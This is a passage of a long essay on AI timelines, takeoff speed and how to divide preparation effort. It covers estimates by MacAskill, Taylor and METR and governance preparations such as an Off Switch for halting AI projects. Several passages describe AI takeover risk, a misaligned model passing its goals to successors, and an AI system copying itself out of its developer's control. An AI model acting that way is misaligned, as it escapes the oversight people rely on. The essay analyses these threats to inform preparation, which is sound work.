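Takeover impact depends on V₀, so preventing a takeover is worth more if the world would handle its other problems well. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated V₀ for the three dates by multiplying four probabilities, each of which assumes that the things in the rows above it have gone well.

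| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as war or an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Society reflects well on its values and bargains well over them | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
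| Value of the future without a takeover | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, but 2035 still comes out best.

Taylor's 76% for 2027 reflects risks from both the United States and China. Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other country, and a 22% chance of a coup if it gets one. China has a 10% chance of such a lead, with about a 50% chance that a tiny group would then hold nearly all power. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves 76%. By 2045 the chance of a coup in a dominant United States falls to 7%, partly because takeoff would probably be slower and the world better prepared, but China's chance of dominance rises to 50%. This is the main reason the value of the future is highest between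 these two dates.

The break-even figures of 29% and 54% come from ratios of values in the bottom row, which are 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 for Taylor and 0.068/0.044 = 1.54 for MacAskill. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if automation came in 2035 should therefore prepare for 2027 instead only if they could cut it by at least 1.29 points in that scenario by Taylor's figures, or 1.54 by MacAskill's. Taylor's values are three to five times as high as MacAskill's, but this hardly affects the advice because only the ratios between dates matter.

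MacAskill and Taylor advise direct workers to prepare for 2027 and funders for 2035, because people who can start at once may well meet that bar and funders probably don't. Funders also gain by waiting because their money can grow. Much of it comes from the effective altruism community, which has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and eight years at that rate would multiply its resources by between two and six. A slower takeoff might also include a period when people can still control AI systems that do research, and a funder could hire any number of these at once. MacAskill and Taylor advise aiming trajectory work at about 2045, because a takeover seems less likely on longer timelines and improvements to the future matter only if there is no takeover. They are less sure of this advice because they can't say whether the possible improvements would be larger or smaller by then.

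MacAskill and Taylor put little trust in their numbers and called several of them "illegible guesses." They initially expected the future to be better if AI arrived later, but the exercise changed their minds, mostly because China is more likely to lead in that case. They thought that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily make the shortest timeline look best. The agreement between their two columns of numbers is also weak evidence, because they worked on the question together and MacAskill took at least one argument from Taylor. They regard the main lesson as conceptual: anyone comparing scenarios should count the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk.

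The estimate also doesn't isolate the effect of takeoff speed. The 30 to 50% premium for 2035 combines the benefits of a slower takeoff and eight more years of learning with the downside of more Chinese influence. A slow takeoff that began in 2027 would have only some of these effects, so the 1.4 multiplier applied to the slow-world coefficients in the worked example is a rough guess that could be too high or too low.

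### Diminishing returns and caution

Because returns diminish, a funder who cares only about expected value will still usually spread money across scenarios. How widely depends on how quickly they diminish, as tlevin's weights show:

| How returns behave | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do not diminish | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four times the money does twice the good | 63% | 19% | 12% | 6% |
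| Every doubling of the money does the same good | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

None of this argument depends on caution. A cautious funder spreads money even when doing so lowers the expected benefit. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI arrives late, returns don't diminish, and the whole budget would remove one percentage point of risk if spent on the scenario that turns out to be real. Spending everything on a late arrival removes 0.7 points on average, and splitting the money evenly removes 0.5. The cautious funder gives up 0.2 points to ensure that some of the money is useful. This is sensible with personal savings, because losing everything hurts much more than doubling the money helps, but a percentage point of risk to humanity's survival counts the same whichever scenario it comes from. The even split mostly protects against the regret that Ord warns about.

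Ord recommends hedging against an early arrival of advanced AI because the world would be least prepared then, so extra work would do more good. He distinguishes this from betting on an early arrival, which would mean acting as though it were certain. He thinks governments should hedge much more, and that the AI safety community may already have gone past hedging.

In the worked example with technical and institutional work, uncertainty about the probability of a fast takeoff gives no extra reason to spread effort. Someone who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 20% or 80% should give technical work 57% of the effort, the same as someone who is sure it is 50%, because only the average probability affects the calculation. Planning for a certain fast takeoff would give technical work 97%, and planning for no fast takeoff would give it 10%. If the probability is 50%, either mistake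 loses about 15% of the achievable reduction in risk.

Spreading work over time differs from dividing it between technical and institutional work. Many of Ord's slow projects are institutional, such as treaties, movements and government careers, but Bengio's slow project is technical. Institutional work can also be quick, and Delaney notes that policy work inside AI companies can matter even on very short timelines.

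### Can a portfolio justify anything?

Almost any project suits some AI timeline or takeoff speed. Researchers who want to continue their current work can therefore claim to be covering that scenario, and a field can describe its work as a portfolio even if nobody in it has changed what they do.

Ord argues that a minister for AI can't assume the most convenient date just because nobody knows when AI will arrive. The minister has to plan for every date that experts find credible, just as a mayor who hears of a 20% chance that a volcano will erupt next year can't act as though the chance were zero. Waiting for the uncertainty to resolve doesn't work either, because it probably won't resolve until AI is already having its effects, and by then only the crudest responses will be possible.

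That rules out ignoring a credible scenario, but it doesn't show how much effort each one deserves or whether the present division is right. No one has measured that division. Ord says he isn't sure whether the community is overcommitted to early dates, because it is hard to know the full portfolio. tlevin suspects, without having counted, that the field is close to the division the leverage weights imply. A commenter under Ord's essay thought there was too little preparation for an early arrival. Delaney would like someone to work out how much of the community's effort goes to each timeline, and a reader suggested a grid with specific projects as rows, arrival dates as columns and a rough score for leverage in each cell. The grid would help identify projects that score low for every date and so don't belong in any portfolio.

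Ord's rule is stricter for an individual than it may sound. If neglect triples the value of quick work, a project with a 20% chance of finishing too late must be nearly four times as good as the best quick alternative, and many comfortable long-term plans would fail that test. Small changes in the forecast should rarely alter the answer. *Enough about AI timelines* goes further and argues that a project sensitive to every update is probably too fragile to be worth doing. That advice is sound for someone whose slow project is ten times better than the alternative, but less useful in close cases like the master's degree, where a modest change in the value of early work reverses the decision.

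## How likely a fast takeoff is

Informed people still disagree widely about how likely a fast takeoff is. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, put the chance at about 30%. Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, probably won't happen but is credible enough to prepare for.

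In November, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Several forecasters then moved their forecasts earlier. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, whose essay *Takeoff speeds* had argued for a slow takeoff, warned that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months.

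### How AI could speed up its own improvement

Building a better AI system takes ideas, code to test them, computing power for experiments, and judgement about the results. If AI did all the work that people now do in this process, each improvement to AI would also improve the research staff. For example, if the software became twice as efficient, a company could run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

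Even when AI does all the research, whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Suppose each doubling of research ability takes k times as much work as the one before. The research force has also doubled in the meantime, so each doubling takes b = k/2 times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if k is less than 2, which makes b less than 1, and slows down if k is more than 2.

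The table illustrates this, using an invented figure of six months for the first doubling. Five doublings multiply research ability by 32, and ten multiply it by about a thousand.

| b | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 13 years |

Acceleration is harder if research depends on experiments that need computing power. Suppose researchers and computing power matter equally, so that research output grows with the square root of each. If the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the researchers multiplies output by only 1.41, and b becomes k/1.41. When k is 1.4, this limit raises b from 0.7 to 0.99, leaving hardly any acceleration. A company could get around part of the limit by buying more chips, choosing its experiments better, or moving to research that needs fewer of them.

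### The AI Futures Project's estimate

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates this process in three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. In the second, it develops research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, it improves itself without human researchers until it reaches superintelligence. The group defines a superintelligent AI as one whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as their lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

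Taste matters most in the fastest simulated takeoffs, because faster coding stops helping once there are not enough chips to run the experiments. The group therefore asks whether better taste alone could make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. With its median assumptions, each doubling takes 20% longer. But doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the group's earlier *AI 2027* model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Takeoffs in the newer model are somewhat faster than these figures imply, because the model also includes growth in computing power.

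With Lifland's assumptions, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows full automation of coding within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, also shifted some probability toward faster takeoffs.

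The group measures takeoff from when AI can do all the coding, which may be well before it reaches human level in other work. The 30% figure therefore implies at least a 30% chance that AI goes from human level to superintelligence within a year. The choice of cut-off also matters, because in the worked example a 30% chance of a fast takeoff gives technical work 34% of the effort, and a 60% chance gives it 68%.

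Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, relies mainly on how quickly AI systems have become more efficient at reaching the same performance, according to the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project prefers to rely on research taste because it expects better taste to drive any explosion. The two groups could therefore agree on the mechanism and still reach different probabilities.

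Neither approach has much data behind it. The AI Futures Project bases only some of its model's inputs on data and calls the rest intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo did not trust the model very much on timelines, and trusted it even less on takeoff speed. The change from the *AI 2027* model came mostly from a new estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste.

Thomas Kwa's criticism of the AI Futures Model concerns only timelines. His alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Changing one of those 33, which governs whether AI's progress on longer tasks speeds up, could move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

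### The measurements at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises a study in which METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks.

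The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

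METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this figure well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

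A doubling of progress would mean that AI is making researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

- Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If each contributes half, doubling the total through algorithms alone means that algorithms have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
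- Better algorithms come from researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays on its old path, researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast, the square of the previous range.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher speed, the necessary increase may be about tenfold.

A tenfold increase here means each researcher does ten days of work in one, which is worth more than hiring nine more people because they would have to coordinate. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold from its internal models. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and the second step depends heavily on how much experiments matter. If researchers contributed only a third and experiments two thirds, the range of 2 to 3 would imply a gain of 8 to 27 times.

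In a separate calculation, Kwa (2026) found a lower minimum, using Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might reach this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought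 those models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

### The measurements at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two weeks after METR's assessment, measured how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
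|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success on the longer tasks grew faster in relative terms, nearly tripling in seven months. It also varied by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

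These numbers are hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain. If researchers at OpenAI worked ten times as fast, they would spend a tenth of their former time on the same work. Agents still need help with 54% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so those tasks would each have to take researchers less than a fifth of the time they used to. That could happen if a short correction were usually enough, but not if researchers often had to do the task themselves. OpenAI's progress may also be accelerating less than Anthropic's.

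*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers were using as much as $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents. Agents and experiments both need computing power, so a company that automates more of its research may run short of it sooner.

### How forecasters changed their minds

Even the AI Futures Project did not expect METR's result. Five days after METR published it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They also found that the speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

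A few months earlier, the same group had found that progress was behind that scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures such as benchmark scores advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which the group raised to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's one-year takeoff would have stretched from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group was comparing different quantities. Benchmark scores can be behind the scenario while AI's contribution to research is ahead of it, and in theory the contribution to research is a better indicator of takeoff.

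After METR's report, all the forecasters in the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Together, the two timeline forecasts give a clue about takeoff speed. Suppose a forecaster expects the superhuman researcher to come first, no earlier than 2027, and gives a 50% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028. They must then see at least an even chance that the second follows the first within a year. But AI that matches top experts at everything is close to where takeoff begins, by the definition used here, and the November forecasts don't give a new probability for the remaining progress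 to superintelligence.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 is somewhat below 50%. If nobody slowed development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people are overreacting, since companies had been reporting faster progress for months.

| Forecast | Estimate | What it concerns |
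|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 30% chance that superintelligence follows full coding automation within a year; 60% within three years | Takeoff speed |
| Kwa's model, published by METR, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development in about 2032 | Timelines only |
| Ord, July 2026 | Intelligence explosion unlikely but credible | Takeoff speed |
| Ord, July 2026 | Median of 2038 for transformative AI | Timelines only |
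| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 | Timelines only |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Timelines only |

Surveys of experts often ask about timelines too, and the answers can depend on the wording. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. These dates are 69 years apart even though the two questions describe nearly the same thing.

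### Ord's reasons for doubt

Ord contrasts the old picture of self-improvement, in which one program rewrites its own code until it is superintelligent, with today's AI research, in which thousands of people and AI systems work together and AI takes over coding and simple experiments first. He thinks coding may not be what limits progress. Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run, notice the important conceptual problems and invent new designs, and he had not seen AI do these things well.

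He also points out that AI has improved fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Training works on these tasks because the system can try many times and learn from each success. This method is impractical for learning to run a profitable café, because the AI would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. Research taste is probably somewhere in between, because an experiment gives a clear result but a good research direction may take months to prove worthwhile.

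Even AI that could do everything a researcher does might not set off an explosion. Progress could level off as the systems became more complex or approached fundamental limits. In the simple calculation above, this would happen if k were more than 2.

METR's report, published four months after Ord recorded the interview, weakens part of his case. AI that is merely good at coding and routine experiments seems to have roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic already. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

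But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where Ord would expect AI to do well. Its findings therefore can't show whether AI will soon produce the rare ideas he thinks progress may need, such as connectionism (building intelligence from networks of simple units) or the idea that intelligence is a form of compression. If progress depends mainly on trying many small improvements, current AI may be able to drive it, and his objection is much weaker.

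Ord still considers self-improvement one of the biggest issues in AI, because a temporary burst of progress would create four dangers:

- AI might speed up capabilities research more than safety research or governance, so that the world would be less prepared when each new level of ability arrived.
- A misaligned model that helped to design its successor could pass on its own goals, and a single bad model could corrupt every later one.
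- People learned to regulate cars and guns from accidents with weaker versions. Five years of progress in one year could skip the small failures that would have prompted new rules.
- When progress is steady, a company that is a year behind stays about a year behind. If progress suddenly accelerates, the leader could gain the equivalent of many years, which would make the race more intense and concentrate power.

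None of these requires an explosion, so someone who agrees with Ord that one is unlikely should still care how much progress speeds up. The simple division into fast and slow takeoffs leaves out the size of the speedup. If AI made five years of progress in one year, then returned to the normal pace while still far from superintelligence, the takeoff would be slow, but a regulator would have little time to respond during that year.

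Ord also expects a delay between superintelligence and its effects on the economy. He compares a new superintelligent system to a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. It would lack practical experience and other people's trust. He estimates that catching up with senior staff could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. *AI as Normal Technology* makes a similar argument, but Ord does not conclude from it that the dangers would be slow to arrive.

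### Why early arrival and fast takeoff may go together

Forethought expects early takeoffs to be faster, mainly because AI can improve software sooner than it can build chip factories. The AI Futures Model gives a similar result. Doublings speed up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model in 17% of all its simulations, and in 35% of those where superhuman coding arrives in 2027. This is partly because assumptions that give automation large effects speed up progress both before and after AI can do all the coding. It is also because the model has a built-in link between how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste. The result is therefore partly an assumption and adds little independent support to Forethought's argument.

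Kokotajlo is not sure the link is real. If advanced AI arrives late, the world will have vast amounts of computing power by then, and the first methods that work may use it very inefficiently. Improving those methods could produce sudden, enormous gains, so on this view a late takeoff could be the fastest.

If Kokotajlo's doubt is justified, the November forecasts of early arrival are weaker evidence of a fast takeoff. METR's finding is more direct evidence about takeoff speed than a forecast of dates, because it measures how much AI is already adding to AI research.

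### What observations could settle

In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected little evidence about takeoff speed to appear in the following year and thought that how people model it mattered more. Less than a year later, a single measurement had changed his group's forecasts more than anything else. Several more measurements could be available within a year or so.

The clearest sign of a fast takeoff would be that progress at the leading companies keeps accelerating. Cotra reasons that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old rate, because the remaining ideas get harder. If progress rises to three or four times the old rate during 2027, the returns to research are probably high enough for a fast takeoff. If it falls back toward the old rate while companies use ever more AI, then ideas or computing power are limiting it.

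Which index to use is disputed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd would watch Anthropic's index most closely, because it probably gives more weight to coding and long tasks than Epoch's does. METR's lower figure for all developers is a reason to watch Epoch's index as well. If the acceleration is real and general, both indices should show it.

Companies can also measure which research tasks still need people. If the faster forecasts are right, coding should soon become almost fully automatic, so OpenAI's 25% success rate on the code that serves its models should rise quickly. A more direct test of Ord's argument would be to have AI systems and experienced researchers choose experiments with the same computing budget, then compare what each group discovers. Using the version of their model that fits METR's result, Lifland and colleagues estimate AI's research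 taste in September 2026 at about the level of a median human researcher, which this test could check.

Regular studies of how much AI speeds up programmers would help too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, now prefer this measure to METR's time horizon, which is based on how long a task takes a person and how reliably AI can do it. The time horizon has become harder to interpret because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to full coding automation. It still affects forecasts, though. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the time horizon trend had sped up. That date is a forecast of when automation will arrive, not of how fast takeoff will be.

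Some disagreements can't be settled in advance, because nobody can measure how hard it is to improve AI that is already better than every human researcher until such AI exists. A few months of data from that period might be the only warning. The earliest measurements would mostly be inside companies that have reasons to keep them private. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have stopped measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much more to build and test. That would make it harder to see whether the trend was still steady or had begun to accelerate sharply.

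## Whether institutional work done early keeps its value in a fast takeoff

The worked example assumed that early institutional work keeps either one-sixth or one-half of its value in a fast takeoff. Both figures were invented, and the best division of effort differed greatly between them. A better estimate depends on which parts of a law, agency or agreement still work when people have only months or weeks to use them, and past emergencies give some evidence about that.

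### Governance before takeoff

David Manheim, who works on policy and catastrophic risk, argued in 2022 that a fast takeoff shortens the time for governing during the transition but not the time before it. He was answering people who argue that governance is useless in a fast takeoff because no government, company or person could respond before it was over. What governments should do with the time beforehand depends on how hard alignment is, and he described three cases.

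If alignment is easy, ordinary training produces helpful systems that people can influence, because the systems' goals are close enough to human values. If takeoff is slow, governance at first looks much as it does now, with rules that help people and AI systems cooperate. If takeoff is fast, human governance soon stops mattering because AI systems replace or improve human institutions. Early institutional work then keeps little of its value, but the loss is small because things go well without it. This assumes that the systems serve people in general. If they faithfully serve a few owners, early rules about who may use them, and for what, still matter a great deal.

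In the intermediate case, researchers can develop methods that align AI, but a careless developer could still build a dangerous system. Governments then have to make sure that developers use those methods on every early powerful system. Most of the work comes before such systems exist, and consists of monitoring progress, writing standards and building safety norms.

Suppose alignment is so hard that a system is safe only if its designers can prove it is, which nobody can do at present. Almost every early attempt to build such a system would then be dangerous, and governments would have to prevent these attempts. In a slow takeoff, some form of policing might hold off disaster while research continues. In a fast takeoff, all the useful governance would happen beforehand, perhaps through intensive monitoring or limits on computing power.

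Manheim argued that the vast majority of governance efforts matter when takeoff is slow and alignment is fairly easy, and that some could do harm otherwise. He named three that he expected to help in every case: monitoring computing power and AI capabilities, greatly improving computer security at AI laboratories, and building norms of care in developing, testing and releasing advanced systems.

A reader objected that speed and difficulty go together. A fast takeoff leaves less time to solve alignment, and a sudden jump in ability could break methods that worked on weaker systems. Manheim preferred to treat difficulty and available time separately. If the reader is right, alignment is hard in most fast takeoffs, and the power to stop a dangerous project keeps more of its value than a standard for running one well.

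### Which work can act at once

An institution can respond within weeks if the slow parts of its work are already behind it. A legislature has to pass a law before anyone can enforce it, and an agency has to recruit engineers before they can judge a model. Once both have happened, a decision may take hours. The work most likely to survive a fast takeoff is therefore:

- rules and legal powers already in force
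- monitoring of computing power and of the most capable models
- staff who understand the systems and have access to them
- working contacts between governments
- emergency measures that officials have drafted and rehearsed

Much of what institutions normally do well is too slow for a fast takeoff. A court case requires a harm, somebody to sue and usually years of argument. Learning by trial and error takes several rounds of mistakes and corrections, and a fast takeoff may allow only one.

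Some institutional work may keep only part of its value in a fast takeoff. A liability rule can make a company more careful before it releases a model, even if no court ever has time to apply the rule. But the company has to believe that courts will still be able to make it pay, and a company that expects to control superintelligence within months may not believe that.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) would also keep only part of its value in a fast takeoff. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, since acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. A fast takeoff would remove most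 of that benefit, because there would be no later policy to inform. The reporting channel and its staff would remain, but developers have 15 days to report an incident, which is about 8% of a six-month takeoff and half of a one-month takeoff.

Skilled staff are useful in the widest range of cases, whereas a rule written for one kind of model can't adapt when the industry or the technology changes. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators with more expertise could respond better if the industry became less concentrated or progress became harder to predict.

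### Radical optionality and the Off Switch

Two proposals from people who want governments to prepare now show how different that preparation can be. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, write from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. They make four assumptions:

- Transformative AI, with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution, could arrive within ten years.
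- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to manage it.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity to provide that oversight takes years.

They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on building the capacity to regulate. Their argument concerns uncertainty about when AI will arrive and what it will be like, but it also applies to uncertainty about takeoff speed. In both cases governments need the capacity beforehand, and a fast takeoff makes a late start worse.

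Most of the measures Winter and Bullock propose would give government information or people. Companies would report to government on their most capable models, and employees who reported serious dangers would have legal protection. Agencies would test models themselves and help laboratories protect the models from theft. A reserve corps of outside experts could advise in an emergency. Winter and Bullock argue that agencies need to be using secure ways of sharing information regularly before a crisis, because they can't improvise them during one.

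They think most of this would be a very small burden on companies. Under a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed during the Biden administration, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. That omission does little harm in a slow takeoff, when a legislature can grant powers once the need is clear. In a fast takeoff, well-informed officials might have to ask Congress for permission to act, and by the essay's count Congress passed only 27 bills into law in 2023. Winter and Bullock offer a partial remedy in conditional rules, which a legislature passes in advance but which take effect only if a specified event occurs. Officials then need no new law in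 the emergency, but somebody has to choose the right trigger years ahead.

MIRI's 2025 research agenda asks governments to build an "Off Switch", the ability to halt dangerous AI projects, before they agree that they need it. They might first use it in an emergency, such as when an AI system has copied itself out of its developer's control. A pause of months or years would follow, and then a longer moratorium.

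According to the agenda, little of this exists yet. It lists open questions such as whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could legally do so, who would give the orders, and whether officials would have more than one way to switch off a data center. Another is which parts need to be ready long in advance and which could be added at short notice. MIRI thinks building the off switch would probably take months or more even if world leaders decided on it tomorrow. If they waited until a fast takeoff had begun, it would probably come too late.

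An Off Switch also works only if somebody notices the danger, judges it correctly, has the authority to order a shutdown, and can enforce the order. If each of these four steps has an independent 70% chance of working, the Off Switch works 24% of the time. At 90% each, it works 66% of the time. Preparing three of the steps very well doesn't help much if nobody has prepared the fourth.

Monitoring computing power is one of the most promising parts of the plan, because advanced AI needs many specialized chips, few companies make them, and large collections of them are hard to hide. But MIRI warns that better algorithms could greatly reduce the number of chips needed. This problem would be worst in the fast takeoff that many people expect, in which AI improves its own software. If software efficiency doubled five times, a project that needed 100,000 chips would need about 3,000, and a monitoring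 system that counted only the largest data centers would miss it.

### What preparation did for COVID-19

About ten weeks passed between the first reports of a new pneumonia in Wuhan and the World Health Organization's description of COVID-19 as a pandemic. Governments had prepared for such an event for years. The Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, but both then had some of the highest death tolls among rich countries. New Zealand, which ranked 35th, kept deaths very low until it had vaccinated most of its people.

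Researchers disagree about whether the scores were this uninformative. Abbey and colleagues (2020, *PLOS ONE*) found that the index did not predict how OECD countries, most of them rich, fared early in the pandemic. Bollyky and colleagues (2022, *The Lancet*) studied 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusting infection and fatality rates for factors outside governments' short-term control, such as the age of the population. Preparedness scores still had no meaningful association with either rate, but countries whose people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections.

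Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, reached a more favorable result. Across 183 countries, they found that those with higher scores had lower age-adjusted excess mortality. Their estimates included deaths that countries failed to report, which matters because a country with poor health services may also undercount its dead and so look safer than it is. But the association did not appear when they used other estimates of excess deaths that relied more heavily on reported figures.

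General capacity therefore probably helped somewhat, but much less than the rankings implied. The index measured whether a country had laboratories and plans, but not whether its leaders would use them well. Trust seems to have mattered more, and a government can't create trust in the middle of an emergency.

Vaccine research provides stronger evidence that early preparation can keep its value. After the coronavirus disease MERS appeared in 2012, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health and several universities learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 around 11 January 2020. By 13 January the institutes and Moderna had settled on a vaccine design, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March.

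Funding and legal authority were also in place before the pandemic. The US defense research agency DARPA had funded Moderna's work on mRNA vaccines since 2013, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, founded in 2017, already had contracts for MERS vaccines. In 2004 Congress had given regulators a way to authorize unapproved medicines in an emergency, which they used for the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020.

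The vaccine's design took two days, and its trials took nine months. Years of earlier research had made the design fast, but nobody could learn in advance whether this vaccine was safe and worked against this virus. If institutional work needed similar testing during a fast takeoff, the takeoff might be over before the testing was. Preparation of this kind keeps most of its value only when what remains to be learned can be learned quickly.

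### What existing powers did in 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 allows a closer comparison, because US officials used old powers and asked for new ones within the same few weeks. In 1932 Congress had allowed the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to lend to businesses other than banks in unusual and urgent circumstances. The Federal Reserve had made no such loans since the 1930s until March 2008, when it used the power to help rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns. On 16 September, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, it used the power again to offer the insurer AIG up to $85 billion. Three days later the Treasury used a fund created in 1934 to guarantee money market funds, from which savers had begun to withdraw their money.

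New legislation took longer. The Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal on 20 September to buy up to $700 billion of bad assets from banks. The House of Representatives voted down a longer version on 29 September, and share prices fell sharply. Congress passed a revised bill on 3 October, 18 days after Lehman's bankruptcy. The Treasury then changed its plan and put money directly into banks, starting on 28 October, 43 days after the bankruptcy.

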